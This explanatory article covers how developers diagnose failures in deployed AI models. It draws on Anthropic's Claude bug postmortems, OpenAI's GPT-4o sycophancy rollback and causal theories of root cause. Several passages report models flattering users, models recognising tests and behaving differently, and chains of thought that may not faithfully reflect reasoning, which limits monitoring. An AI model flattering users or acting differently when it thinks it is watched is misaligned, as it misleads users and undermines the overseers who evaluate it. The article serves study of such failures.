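# Finding the causes of failures in deployed AI models whose inner workings are not understood

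## How a deployed model is built, changed and investigated

On March 26, 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed Claude Code, a programming tool built on its Claude models, to clear a model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool clear it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Engineers needed over a week to find the bug and fixed it on April 10, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

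A deployed model is one that people are using, not one that only its developer is testing. Engineers use the term "behavioural regression" for a change for the worse in how such a model answers or acts, compared with an earlier version. Models have begun to flatter their users, insult them, lose track of a task or take reckless actions. The developer then looks for the cause and often publishes a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. Nobody can yet tell why a large model behaved as it did just by looking inside it, so most investigators work from indirect evidence. They compare versions, remove components and search the training records. How much that evidence can explain depends a good deal on which part of the system failed.

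### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot such as ChatGPT consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it continues a piece of text. The weights get their first useful values in pretraining, when the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, as do many habits that nobody chose, so a different mix of text can change the model's knowledge, style and attitude together. Undoing the effects of a mix means repeating pretraining, the most expensive part of the work, so a developer usually corrects the model in later training and saves the new mix for the next model. OpenAI,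 the company behind ChatGPT, reported in September 2026 that it had improved the alignment of its model GPT-6 Astra (roughly, how well the model keeps to its developer's intentions) through changes that began with the pretraining data.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on example answers. People write some of the examples and existing models write others, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an over-flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Training on the examples makes similar answers more probable, so a quirk can pass from one model to its successor through the examples the older model wrote. A developer who wants to remove the quirk has to filter the examples and train again.

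Reinforcement learning works on answers the model produces itself. The developer gives the model a prompt, collects several answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. Each source of scores is a reward signal, and OpenAI uses several at once, covering matters such as whether an answer is correct, safe and to the user's liking. Their relative weighting shapes the finished model. OpenAI did not give its formula, but in the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum:

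R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the score from one signal and each w is the importance the developer attaches to it. Some invented numbers illustrate the risk of adding a signal. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only accuracy counts, the blunt answer scores higher. If the developer keeps accuracy at a weight of 1 and adds approval at a weight above 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, and training starts to favour flattery even though the accuracy signal hasn't changed.

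The effects of a reward can also spread beyond the conversations in which the developer gave it. OpenAI found that rewards it had applied only under a "Nerdy" personality setting had probably made its models mention goblins without that setting too (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

A developer cannot remove the effect of one reward signal from a model's finished weights. It can put an earlier version back into service, which is called a rollback, but this also loses whatever else the update had improved. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. A rollback also doesn't fix models already in development. GPT-5.5 was in training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblins, so the company resorted to adding an instruction against them.

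The system prompt is the set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that a developer puts before every conversation. Changing it requires no training and can alter a model's manner overnight. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI used it to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A change can also do damage that its wording does not suggest. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep the text between its actions to 25 words or fewer, and its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. In combination with other prompt changes, this made the model worse at programming, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. Because a prompt is so quick to edit, developers can also use it as a temporary first fix. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night, before starting the full rollback on Monday.

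Other text reaches the model along with the user's question. Memory features add notes from the user's earlier conversations, and search tools add retrieved pages. Two people who ask the same question may therefore give the model different inputs, and one may see a failure that the other doesn't. OpenAI observed cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Deleting a stored note or switching memory off is easier than reproducing the failure, which requires the same notes and web pages, and the pages may have changed.

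Product code decides what the model receives and with which settings. The Claude Code bug was in this layer. Anthropic also changed this layer on March 4, 2026, when it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. This cut waiting times, but users complained that the tool had become less intelligent. The serving layer, beneath the product code, consists of the chips and programs that run the weights. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how faults in routing, server configuration and a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip) degraded answers in August and September 2025. In its worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to one model. Engineers can repair faults in either layer with an ordinary software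 change, without changing the weights.

A change that is easy to undo can still cause a failure that lasts for weeks. The three changes that Anthropic reversed in spring 2026 were each small, but the word limits stayed in place for 4 days, the deletion bug for 15 and the lower reasoning setting for 34. The 34-day delay was partly deliberate, because Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible so that users would change it themselves. The changes also overlapped and affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like one vague decline, which the company at first found hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

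### How an update reaches users

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year. According to OpenAI, its teams test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate model. Combining them makes it harder to find the cause of a later failure, because ten adjustments have 1,024 possible combinations, including the one that leaves them all out, and no developer trains and tests a model for each.

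The company then checks the candidate in several ways. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. In expert spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced employees talk to the model and judge whether it feels right. Safety evaluations mostly cover harm that malicious users might attempt, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health; a bad result on these can stop a launch. For some models the company adds tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which testers attack the model. Finally, the company gives the candidate to a limited number of users in a small A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those for the existing model.

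Each of these checks can miss something. A fixed set of prompts covers only what its makers thought of, and an A/B test measures what people like at the time, so it is a poor way to detect flattery. When checks fail to catch a fault before or soon after release, that failure is a missed detection. It needs a separate explanation from the fault, because learning why nobody noticed a problem does not show what caused it. Until 2025, OpenAI had used its measurements of deception and hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) mainly to track progress. After the GPT-4o episode, it committed to letting such behaviour problems block a launch, if necessary on qualitative evidence.

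OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method the company has added to this routine, called Deployment Simulation. Engineers take recent conversations, remove identifying details and the old model's last reply, and have the candidate model write a new one. They then count the cases of misbehaviour in the new replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company registered its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release. Across the models studied, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around ten times larger.

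The method is especially useful for studying behaviour because models often recognise tests and may act differently in them. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the items in some conventional evaluations. The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to the older checks.

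Two OpenAI documents from late 2026 describe the company's testing more broadly. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. *How we measure alignment*, from December, divides the measurement of alignment into fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The May 2025 list of checks is therefore out of date, though it is probably still the fullest step-by-step public account of how an ordinary ChatGPT update is released. More testing does not remove the need for investigation afterwards. Sheahan (2026) argued in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's research blog, that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

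### What it means to call a model opaque

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can inspect every weight in their own models and record every multiplication that turns a question into an answer. The models are still opaque because, for most behaviour, developers lack mechanistic understanding, which means knowing which computations inside the model lead from the input to the output, in terms a person can follow. The behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, most of which contribute to many different answers, rather than on readable instructions such as "agree with the user".

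In conventional software, engineers can confirm the cause of a fault by reading the code. Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an outage made up for teaching, in which a search engine for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes after news of an undiscovered sonnet multiplies its traffic by 88. Twenty-four minutes into the outage, an engineer sees in the logs that the servers have run out of file descriptors, the handles a program uses for open files. She then reads the code and confirms that it leaks them whenever someone searches for a word missing from the collection. When a model has picked up a habit in training, there is no equivalent code to read, and the usual search for a faulty line can fail even if the investigators make no mistakes.

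Only the weights are opaque in this way. Developers can read the prompts, product code and serving code, so they can sometimes explain a regression completely without understanding the model. Anyone can also read the 25-word limit that Anthropic put in Claude Code's system prompt, but its effect on programming depends on the weights, and weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic found the harm by ablation, which means removing one component, in this case a line of the prompt, to see what changes. The limit had caused a 3% drop on one of a broader set of evaluations.

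Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Investigators can read this text, called the chain of thought, but it is an output of the model and may not describe the underlying computation faithfully or in full. OpenAI uses it to detect some kinds of misbehaviour and has warned that detection may fail if future models reason less legibly or leave out important steps.

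### Where the postmortem comes from

The word "postmortem" comes from medicine, where it means the examination of a dead body to find the cause of death. According to O'Reilly's *Postmortems*, many programmers adopted it because they think of a process that has stopped as having died. The central rule in Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on keeping large services running, is that a postmortem should be blameless. The chapter traces this rule to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The writers of a postmortem assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, and they ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. They avoid blame because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems.

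Google's teams decide in advance which incidents require a postmortem. Common criteria are data loss, a visible decline in service beyond some threshold, an emergency rollback, or a monitoring failure that left people to discover the problem manually. The postmortem usually opens with a summary and a measure of the impact. It then covers the root causes (the factors whose removal would have prevented the failure), the trigger, and how staff detected and ended the problem. After that it lists repairs, each with an owner, followed by the lessons and a minute-by-minute timeline. Senior engineers review the draft and check, among other things, whether the analysis of causes went deep enough.

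The trigger is the change or event after which a failure began, and it has its own heading because it often differs from the cause. In the Shakespeare case, the trigger was a surge in traffic, but the leak was already in the code. Triggers tend to be easy to find. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Among the eight most common triggers, new program versions accounted for 37% of outages and configuration changes for another 31%. An engineer who first checks what the company has just changed will therefore find the trigger about two times in three. Causes were more mixed, with software faults making up 41%, failures in the development process 20% and the behaviour of complex systems 17%.

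AI developers have adopted much of the format of outage postmortems. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update to a good outage postmortem, except that the fault was in the model's personality. OpenAI went further in September 2026 by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing unwanted model behaviour, together with six reports from the previous six months.

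The form's heading for root causes transfers least well. Asking what has just changed still works, but a new model is an entire set of weights that combines many adjustments. The engineer in the Shakespeare case could point to a leak in the code, while OpenAI's "early assessment", a week after it released the GPT-4o update, was that each of several training changes "may have played a part".

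## What it means to call something the root cause

Saying that a change "played a part" in a failure doesn't specify its role. Postmortems use different terms for the possible roles, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them.

An airline runs a customer-service chatbot that checks the airline's policy pages before it answers. In early March, an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to decide in the customer's favour when the policy does not cover a case. Nothing goes wrong for three weeks. Then a storm grounds 200 flights, and thousands of passengers ask about refunds for bad weather, which the policy pages do not cover. In 40% of these conversations, the chatbot promises a refund that the airline does not owe. When the engineers delete the line and ask the chatbot the same questions, it promises such a refund in 2% of conversations.

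The storm is the trigger, because the failure began with it. The gap in the policy pages is a contributing factor, a condition that made the failure possible but did not cause it alone. The airline calls the line in the prompt the root cause because the failure would not have happened without it and deleting it should keep the failure from recurring. Calling it the root cause is partly a judgement about the future. A new policy page on weather would also have prevented the bad promises, but it would not help when customers ask about the next strike and no page covers their questions.

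The case also includes a missed detection. All 500 questions in the airline's test set concerned cases that the policy covers, and its monitoring counted complaints, but customers seldom complain about being offered money. Under some theories, an omission can be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a gardener whose failure to water a plant kills it. By that standard, the gaps in the test set also caused the failure, since a better test set would have kept the line from reaching customers. But a better test set would have stopped many other faults as well, and its absence does not explain why this chatbot gave money away.

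### The counterfactual test and two hard cases

The airline's claim about the prompt relies on a counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test: C counts as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about a particular event, such as that thirty years of smoking gave one man cancer last year. A postmortem makes a claim about a particular event, but the evidence is often general. The airline's engineers showed that the line in the prompt raises the rate of bad promises, and inferred that it was responsible for those made during the storm. If the line never prevents a bad promise, that inference is right for about 38 of every 40 bad promises, but nobody can tell which ones.

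The test can mislead when several changes are made together. Suppose the airline's next update combines changes A, B and C, and the rate of bad promises again rises from 2% to 40%. The table gives two invented explanations. In the first, A and B can each cause the rise alone and C is harmless, while in the second, the rise happens only when all three are present.

| Changes in the update | A or B is enough | All three are needed |
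|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 40% | 2% |
| B only | 40% | 2% |
| C only | 2% | 2% |
| A and B | 40% | 2% |
| A and C | 40% | 2% |
| B and C | 40% | 2% |
| A, B and C | 40% | 40% |

In the first case, an engineer who removes A from the full update still sees 40%, because B is a backup for it. Removing B alone makes no difference either. By the but-for test, neither change is a cause, although together they account for all the damage. Halpern illustrates the problem with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Most people would still call her throw the cause.

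Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, developed a definition to deal with such cases. An investigator lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for how each depends on the others. Under Halpern's 2015 version, a fact or set of facts is a cause if it meets three conditions. First, it and the failure both happened. Second, changing it would have prevented the failure, with some of the other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. This excludes irrelevant extras, so a dropped cigarette may cause a fire, but a dropped cigarette and a sneeze do not count as a cause together. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because removing it would not save the bottle, whichever other variables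 we hold at their actual values.

This solution depends on knowing whose rock hit. For the chatbot, engineers would need to know whether A or B led to a given promise inside the model, which they usually cannot observe. Without that knowledge, the case resembles another of Halpern's, in which a match and a bolt of lightning could each have burned down a forest. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each is a cause. Under the 2015 version, the pair is the cause and each member is part of it. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to prove any definition right, so he tries only to show that one is useful. For an engineer, the 2015 answer is probably more useful, because the repair has to remove both.

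In the second case the but-for test works well. Removing any one change from the full update brings the rate back to 2%, so all three are causes, and the airline can drop whichever it values least. The opposite procedure, adding changes to the old version, fails here because each change looks harmless on its own, and so does every pair. A developer that tests changes one at a time before combining them can therefore release a bad update even though every test passed.

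An investigator who does not know which case applies can both add single changes to the old version and remove single changes from the new one. Even together, these tests can miss the cause. If A and B do damage only together, C and D do the same damage only together, and the update contains all four, then adding any one change to the old version does not cause the damage, and removing any one from the new version does not prevent it.

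An update with n changes has 2ⁿ possible combinations of those changes, which is 8 for three changes and 1,048,576 for twenty. Rolling back the whole update compares only two combinations, the version with every change and the version with none. In both columns of the table, the rollback lowers the rate from 40% to 2%. If nothing else changed at the same time, the developer learns that the cause was somewhere in the update, but not which change or changes were responsible.

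Delta debugging is a faster way for programmers to search than trying every combination. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the algorithm as testing subsets of the possible causes until every one that remains matters to the failure. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022) gives the worst case as n² + 3n tests for n changes, which is 130 for ten changes and 460 for twenty. However, the algorithm guarantees only that removing any one of the remaining changes would stop the failure. In the first column of the table, the search would end with either A or B, depending on the order of the tests, and a developer who then removed only that change would still have the failure. The other difficulty is that every test of a change to training requires training another model.

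### One condition among several

Even a well-tested root cause is seldom enough to produce a failure alone. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the example of experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight, and that it was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. On Mackie's account, they mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the fire, that all of those conditions were present, and that no other sufficient set was present.

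Mackie called such a factor an inus condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Another factor might have filled the same place, so *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant", a word Mackie also used. A is an inus condition of P if P happens exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is enough without the other. For the airline, P is the bad promises, A is the line in the prompt, and X is the missing policy together with the questions about weather. Y covers every other route to the same result, such as training that made the model too generous.

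Investigators do not need to list everything in X and Y. Mackie regarded this as an ordinary feature of causal knowledge, and it helps anyone studying a system that nobody fully understands. But investigators do need some reason to believe that Y was absent. The fire experts could get one by tracing the fire's path through the house. For a habit that a model learned in training, Y's absence is usually the hardest part of the claim to support.

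Mackie also explained that two careful people can name different causes for one event because they are making different comparisons. Suppose a man exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may explain why he has cancer now and did not have it before, but it cannot explain why he has it and other exposed men do not. Mackie called the range of comparison the causal field. The storm was the trigger for the airline's chatbot failure if we compare the chatbot with itself over the previous three weeks, but if we compare it with other airlines' chatbots during the same storm, we find that the line was the root cause.

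What people consider normal also affects which cause they choose. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) found that equations alone do not match people's judgements about causes, and added a theory of defaults, roughly what one expects to be the case. Storms are normal in March, while an instruction to give money away is odd, which is probably another reason to blame the instruction. The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl) evaluates every causal claim relative to a particular model of the situation. If the airline's list of variables leaves out the rules for approving changes to prompts, the investigator cannot identify those rules as a cause.

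### Changing one thing and nothing else

The counterfactual test requires an investigator to remove C, which can be done well or badly. Philosophers such as James Woodward hold that if C is a cause of E, then changing C in the right way changes E. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the barometer as an example of something that accompanies an effect without causing it. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the two occur together, but pushing the needle doesn't produce a storm.

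The right way to change C is "surgical". Woodward sets four conditions an intervention must meet to show how one thing, such as a line in the prompt, affects another, such as refunds. The intervention alone must determine whether the line is in the prompt. It must not affect refunds except through that line. It must not result from something that affects refunds by another route. It must leave the other causes of bad promises unchanged.

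These conditions are easy to break. If the airline deletes the line and installs a newer model in the same maintenance session, the session affects refunds through both changes. If it deletes the line because the storm is over, the end of the storm has both prompted the deletion and stopped the questions. A subtler problem is that deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which may itself change the model's behavior. This resembles the placebo effect, where patients improve because they were given a pill, whatever was in it. A careful engineer would also try replacing the line with a harmless one of the same length.

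The size of the effect is then a difference between two averages:

effect of C = E[Y | do(C present), B] − E[Y | do(C absent), B]

Y is the outcome, 1 for a bad promise and 0 otherwise, and E is its average. "Do" means that someone set C deliberately instead of just observing it. B stands for the background conditions, which can greatly change the effect of C. During the storm, the effect of the line is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. In an ordinary week, when the policy covers nearly every question, it might be 0.021 − 0.020 = 0.001. An engineer who tested the line only on ordinary questions would have found almost no effect, which is correct for ordinary weeks but not for the storm.

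### The objection to a single root cause

Many researchers who study accidents in hospitals, aircraft and chemical plants doubt that investigators should look for a root cause at all. Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems have many layers of defence, such as backup equipment, procedures and trained staff, which usually work. A catastrophe therefore requires several small faults at once, each of them necessary but only the combination sufficient. Some faults are always present, because removing them all would cost too much and it is hard to see beforehand which will matter. An investigator will therefore find several contributors to an accident, and Cook concludes that singling out one as the root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific, not a technical understanding of failure.

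Cook also argues that a fix aimed at the last step before an accident prevents little, because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing and the same accident was already unlikely to happen again. Such a fix may complicate the system and so create new ways to fail. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies Cook's view to computer infrastructure. It observes that engineers close to an outage often find the subject uncomfortable and want the investigation over, which encourages simple answers.

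Cook's premises support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If every contributor was necessary, each passes the but-for test, and the accident had many causes. That is a reason not to call any one of them "the" root cause, but it can still be true that the airline's line caused the refunds. Cook is also writing about well-defended systems. A chatbot whose makers rely on 500 test questions has fewer defences, so one bad instruction can do a lot of damage.

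Naming one root cause involves deciding where to stop asking why. Suppose a chatbot promised refunds because of a line in its prompt. The line was there because a manager wanted fewer complaints. Nobody reviewed it because the company doesn't require reviews of prompts, and the chain of causes continues up to the budget. All of these answers are true, and an investigator could stop at any of them. A presentation published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, calls the choice arbitrary and suggests that people usually settle on an operator or a physical failure because management pressures and design decisions do not appear as events in the chain.

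If an investigation stops too early, the failure can happen again. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The investigation blamed a failed double-check and the presence of two lenses in the operating room, one of them brought by an assistant. The hospital responded with training, better records, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had picked it. Peerally and colleagues warn that investigators may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation thinks it cannot change. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* reports that investigators sometimes identify causes and then omit them from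 the record, often because of office politics. An AI company that investigates its own product could also settle for a convenient cause or leave causes out of its report.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the engineer Leveson (2026) divides causes into three levels: the events themselves, the conditions that directly produced them, and the weaknesses in design, management or oversight that allowed those conditions. Her main example is the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. The safety devices worked as designed, but one of them closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, which trapped the gas building up in the reactor. Everyone believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst, because scientists had once shown this. The catalyst's composition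 had since changed, and nobody had repeated the test.

Moerdijk and many software failures are hard to explain by looking for a broken part. Leveson argues that software usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation where that is unsafe. The airline's chatbot, for example, was following its instructions.

Her method for investigating accidents is called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). For each person and organisation involved, from operators up to regulators, the investigator asks what they were responsible for, what they did that was unsafe, what they wrongly believed, and what circumstances explain their actions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies this to Comair flight 5191, which took off from a runway too short for it at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The aircraft had no fault. The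 crew thought they were on the longer runway. Building work had changed the route to it, their chart did not show the change, and the airline had received a notice by fax but left it out of the flight papers. A single controller was handling both the tower and the radar. An investigation that stopped at the pilots' mistake would have left these other conditions unchanged.

A programmer who accepts the objection that everything contributed to a failure still has to decide which line to edit. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* divides debugging into reproducing a failure, finding its root cause and correcting the error. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on accident reports, distinguishes root causes, which threaten future safety, from the causal factors that explain one incident. This gives a reason for choosing some causes over others. The critics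 do not reject root cause analysis outright. Peerally and colleagues call it promising, and Leveson says that her approach extends the older assumptions without discarding them. There is little evidence that either approach prevents accidents. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer on patient safety, finds few data to support the traditional method, and Leveson says that scientific evaluations of the newer tools are only beginning.

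Naming a root cause is best understood as choosing what to repair and predicting that the failure will not come back. Outsiders can check the prediction even if they dispute the choice of repair. In the case of the hospital with the wrong lenses, the prediction proved wrong within a year.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists six main ways investigators can support a claim about a cause, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is a convenience for comparing investigations and is not an established scale.

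| Evidence | What investigators find | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The failure began after the suspected change | Changes made after the failure began | Everything else that changed around that date |
| Concentration | The failure is more common where the suspected factor is present | Factors that affect everyone equally, as the whole explanation | Anything else the affected users or conversations share |
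| Reversal | The failure stops after the developer undoes the change, often along with others | Factors that stayed in place, as sufficient causes | Which of the undone changes mattered, and whether something else ended the failure |
| Isolated change | The failure rate moves when investigators alter one factor in the failing system and hold the rest fixed | The factors held fixed, as explanations of the difference | What else the factor needed, and its effect in other conditions |
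| Reproduction | The failure appears when investigators add the factor to a setting that was free of it | The idea that the factor cannot do this damage | Whether it did the damage in the real incident |
| Traced mechanism | Investigators can follow each step from the factor to the failure | Coincidence, and backup causes that never came into play | Why the factor was there, and how many of the failures took this path |

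Timing and concentration are observational evidence, so both are subject to the barometer problem: they can point to something that accompanies the failure without causing it. At the airline, timing alone would have pointed to the storm. Concentration would have been more helpful, because the bad promises clustered in conversations where the chatbot had found no relevant policy, but the engineers could not have used it to determine whether to blame the missing page or the instruction about missing pages. Reversal involves undoing a change, but in an emergency developers tend to undo several at once, so they may not learn which one mattered.

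In the earlier example, isolated change meant removing a factor from the new version, and reproduction meant adding it to the old one. Neither is always better. When either A or B was enough to cause the damage, adding A to the old version revealed its effect, but removing A from the new version did not. When the damage needed all three changes, only removing A revealed its effect. The amount of evidence also matters. A large difference across 10,000 conversations deserves more confidence than a single striking example, whichever row of the table it belongs to.

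When either of two causes would have been enough to produce a failure, tracing the mechanism would show which one did. Engineers can rarely trace the mechanism behind behaviour that comes from a model's weights, and researchers disagree about whether the other five kinds of evidence can make up for its absence.

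## Faults in serving and product code: Claude in 2025 and 2026

Engineers are much more likely to trace the mechanism of a failure when the fault lies in software they can read rather than in the model's weights. In September 2025 and again in April 2026, Anthropic attributed a decline in Claude to the software around the model. Both times it denied having weakened the model on purpose.

The claim that a model is unchanged covers only its weights. A mistake in the product or serving code can still ruin an answer, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell this from a worse model. A developer can check whether the weights changed by comparing the weight files. Anthropic published no such comparison in either case, so outsiders have to take its word about the weights. They can still judge how well the faults it named explain what users saw.

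### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) starts with a routing error. From August 5, the company sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

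About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. A small error rate can affect that many people because each person sends many requests. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). But the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. Some users therefore had whole conversations go badly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic counted the misrouted requests but did not report how much worse the answers were or why those servers handled short requests badly.

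The second bug began on August 25, when engineers installed a wrong configuration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A reply to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers undid the change on September 2.

The third bug is the best documented. The model gives every possible next token a probability. The serving code ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws one of those at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 after "The capital of France is" and a few other words share the rest, the code will nearly always draw "Paris". If a fault drops "Paris" from the list, the code draws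 one of the other words, and the sentence is wrong even though the model computed the right probabilities.

The model is too large for one chip, so the work of ranking tokens by probability is spread over many chips, and their results have to agree. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting for randomness, was zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3008 differ in 32 bits but round to the same value in the 16-bit format. Operations could therefore disagree about which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was lost.

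On August 26, 2025, engineers released new code that fixed the mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had been hiding another fault. The code used a fast, approximate method to find the top tokens, which should make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before and after it, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

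The August 26 release triggered the failure, but its root cause was the fault in the approximate method. From their first diagnosis, the engineers had concluded that the workaround was no longer needed, which proved wrong as soon as they removed it. This time they isolated the fault in a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one, even though it was slightly slower.

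Anthropic traced how the bug worked, but it had stronger evidence of harm for some models than for others. It confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. For Sonnet 4, engineers could not reproduce the problem even after a long investigation, but they reverted the code as a precaution.

### Why the bugs looked like random decline

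| Bug | Dates on Anthropic's own service | Models | Symptom | Services run by Amazon and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 to September 4, with the last repairs by September 16 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's, under 0.0004% on Google's |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to 28 (Opus 4 and 4.1) or September 2 (Sonnet 4) | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Stray foreign characters, syntax errors | None |
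| Compiler fault | August 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most probable token sometimes missing | None |

Three Sonnet 4 users could have had different experiences on August 30. One who reached Claude through Google might have seen nothing unusual, another might have been routed to the wrong server and received poor responses all afternoon, and a third might have received the Thai greeting. Their accounts would conflict even though all three were true, and a search for a single cause would fail because there wasn't one.

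Looking for a recent change did not help much either. Complaints jumped on August 29, when a routine load-balancing change exposed many more people to a bug that was already 24 days old. Engineers did not immediately connect the change with the quality of answers.

Anthropic gave several reasons for missing the faults. Its evaluations were noisy and did not pick up what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also restrict when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often could not look at the failures they needed to reproduce.

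Anthropic published its diagnosis in stages. On September 9 it announced two bugs in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident record on its status page. Their dates and affected models match the routing error and the compiler fault. The announcement did not mention the corrupted output, which engineers had stopped a week earlier, and Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1, one of the models the corruption had affected. On September 12 it added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the compiler fault.

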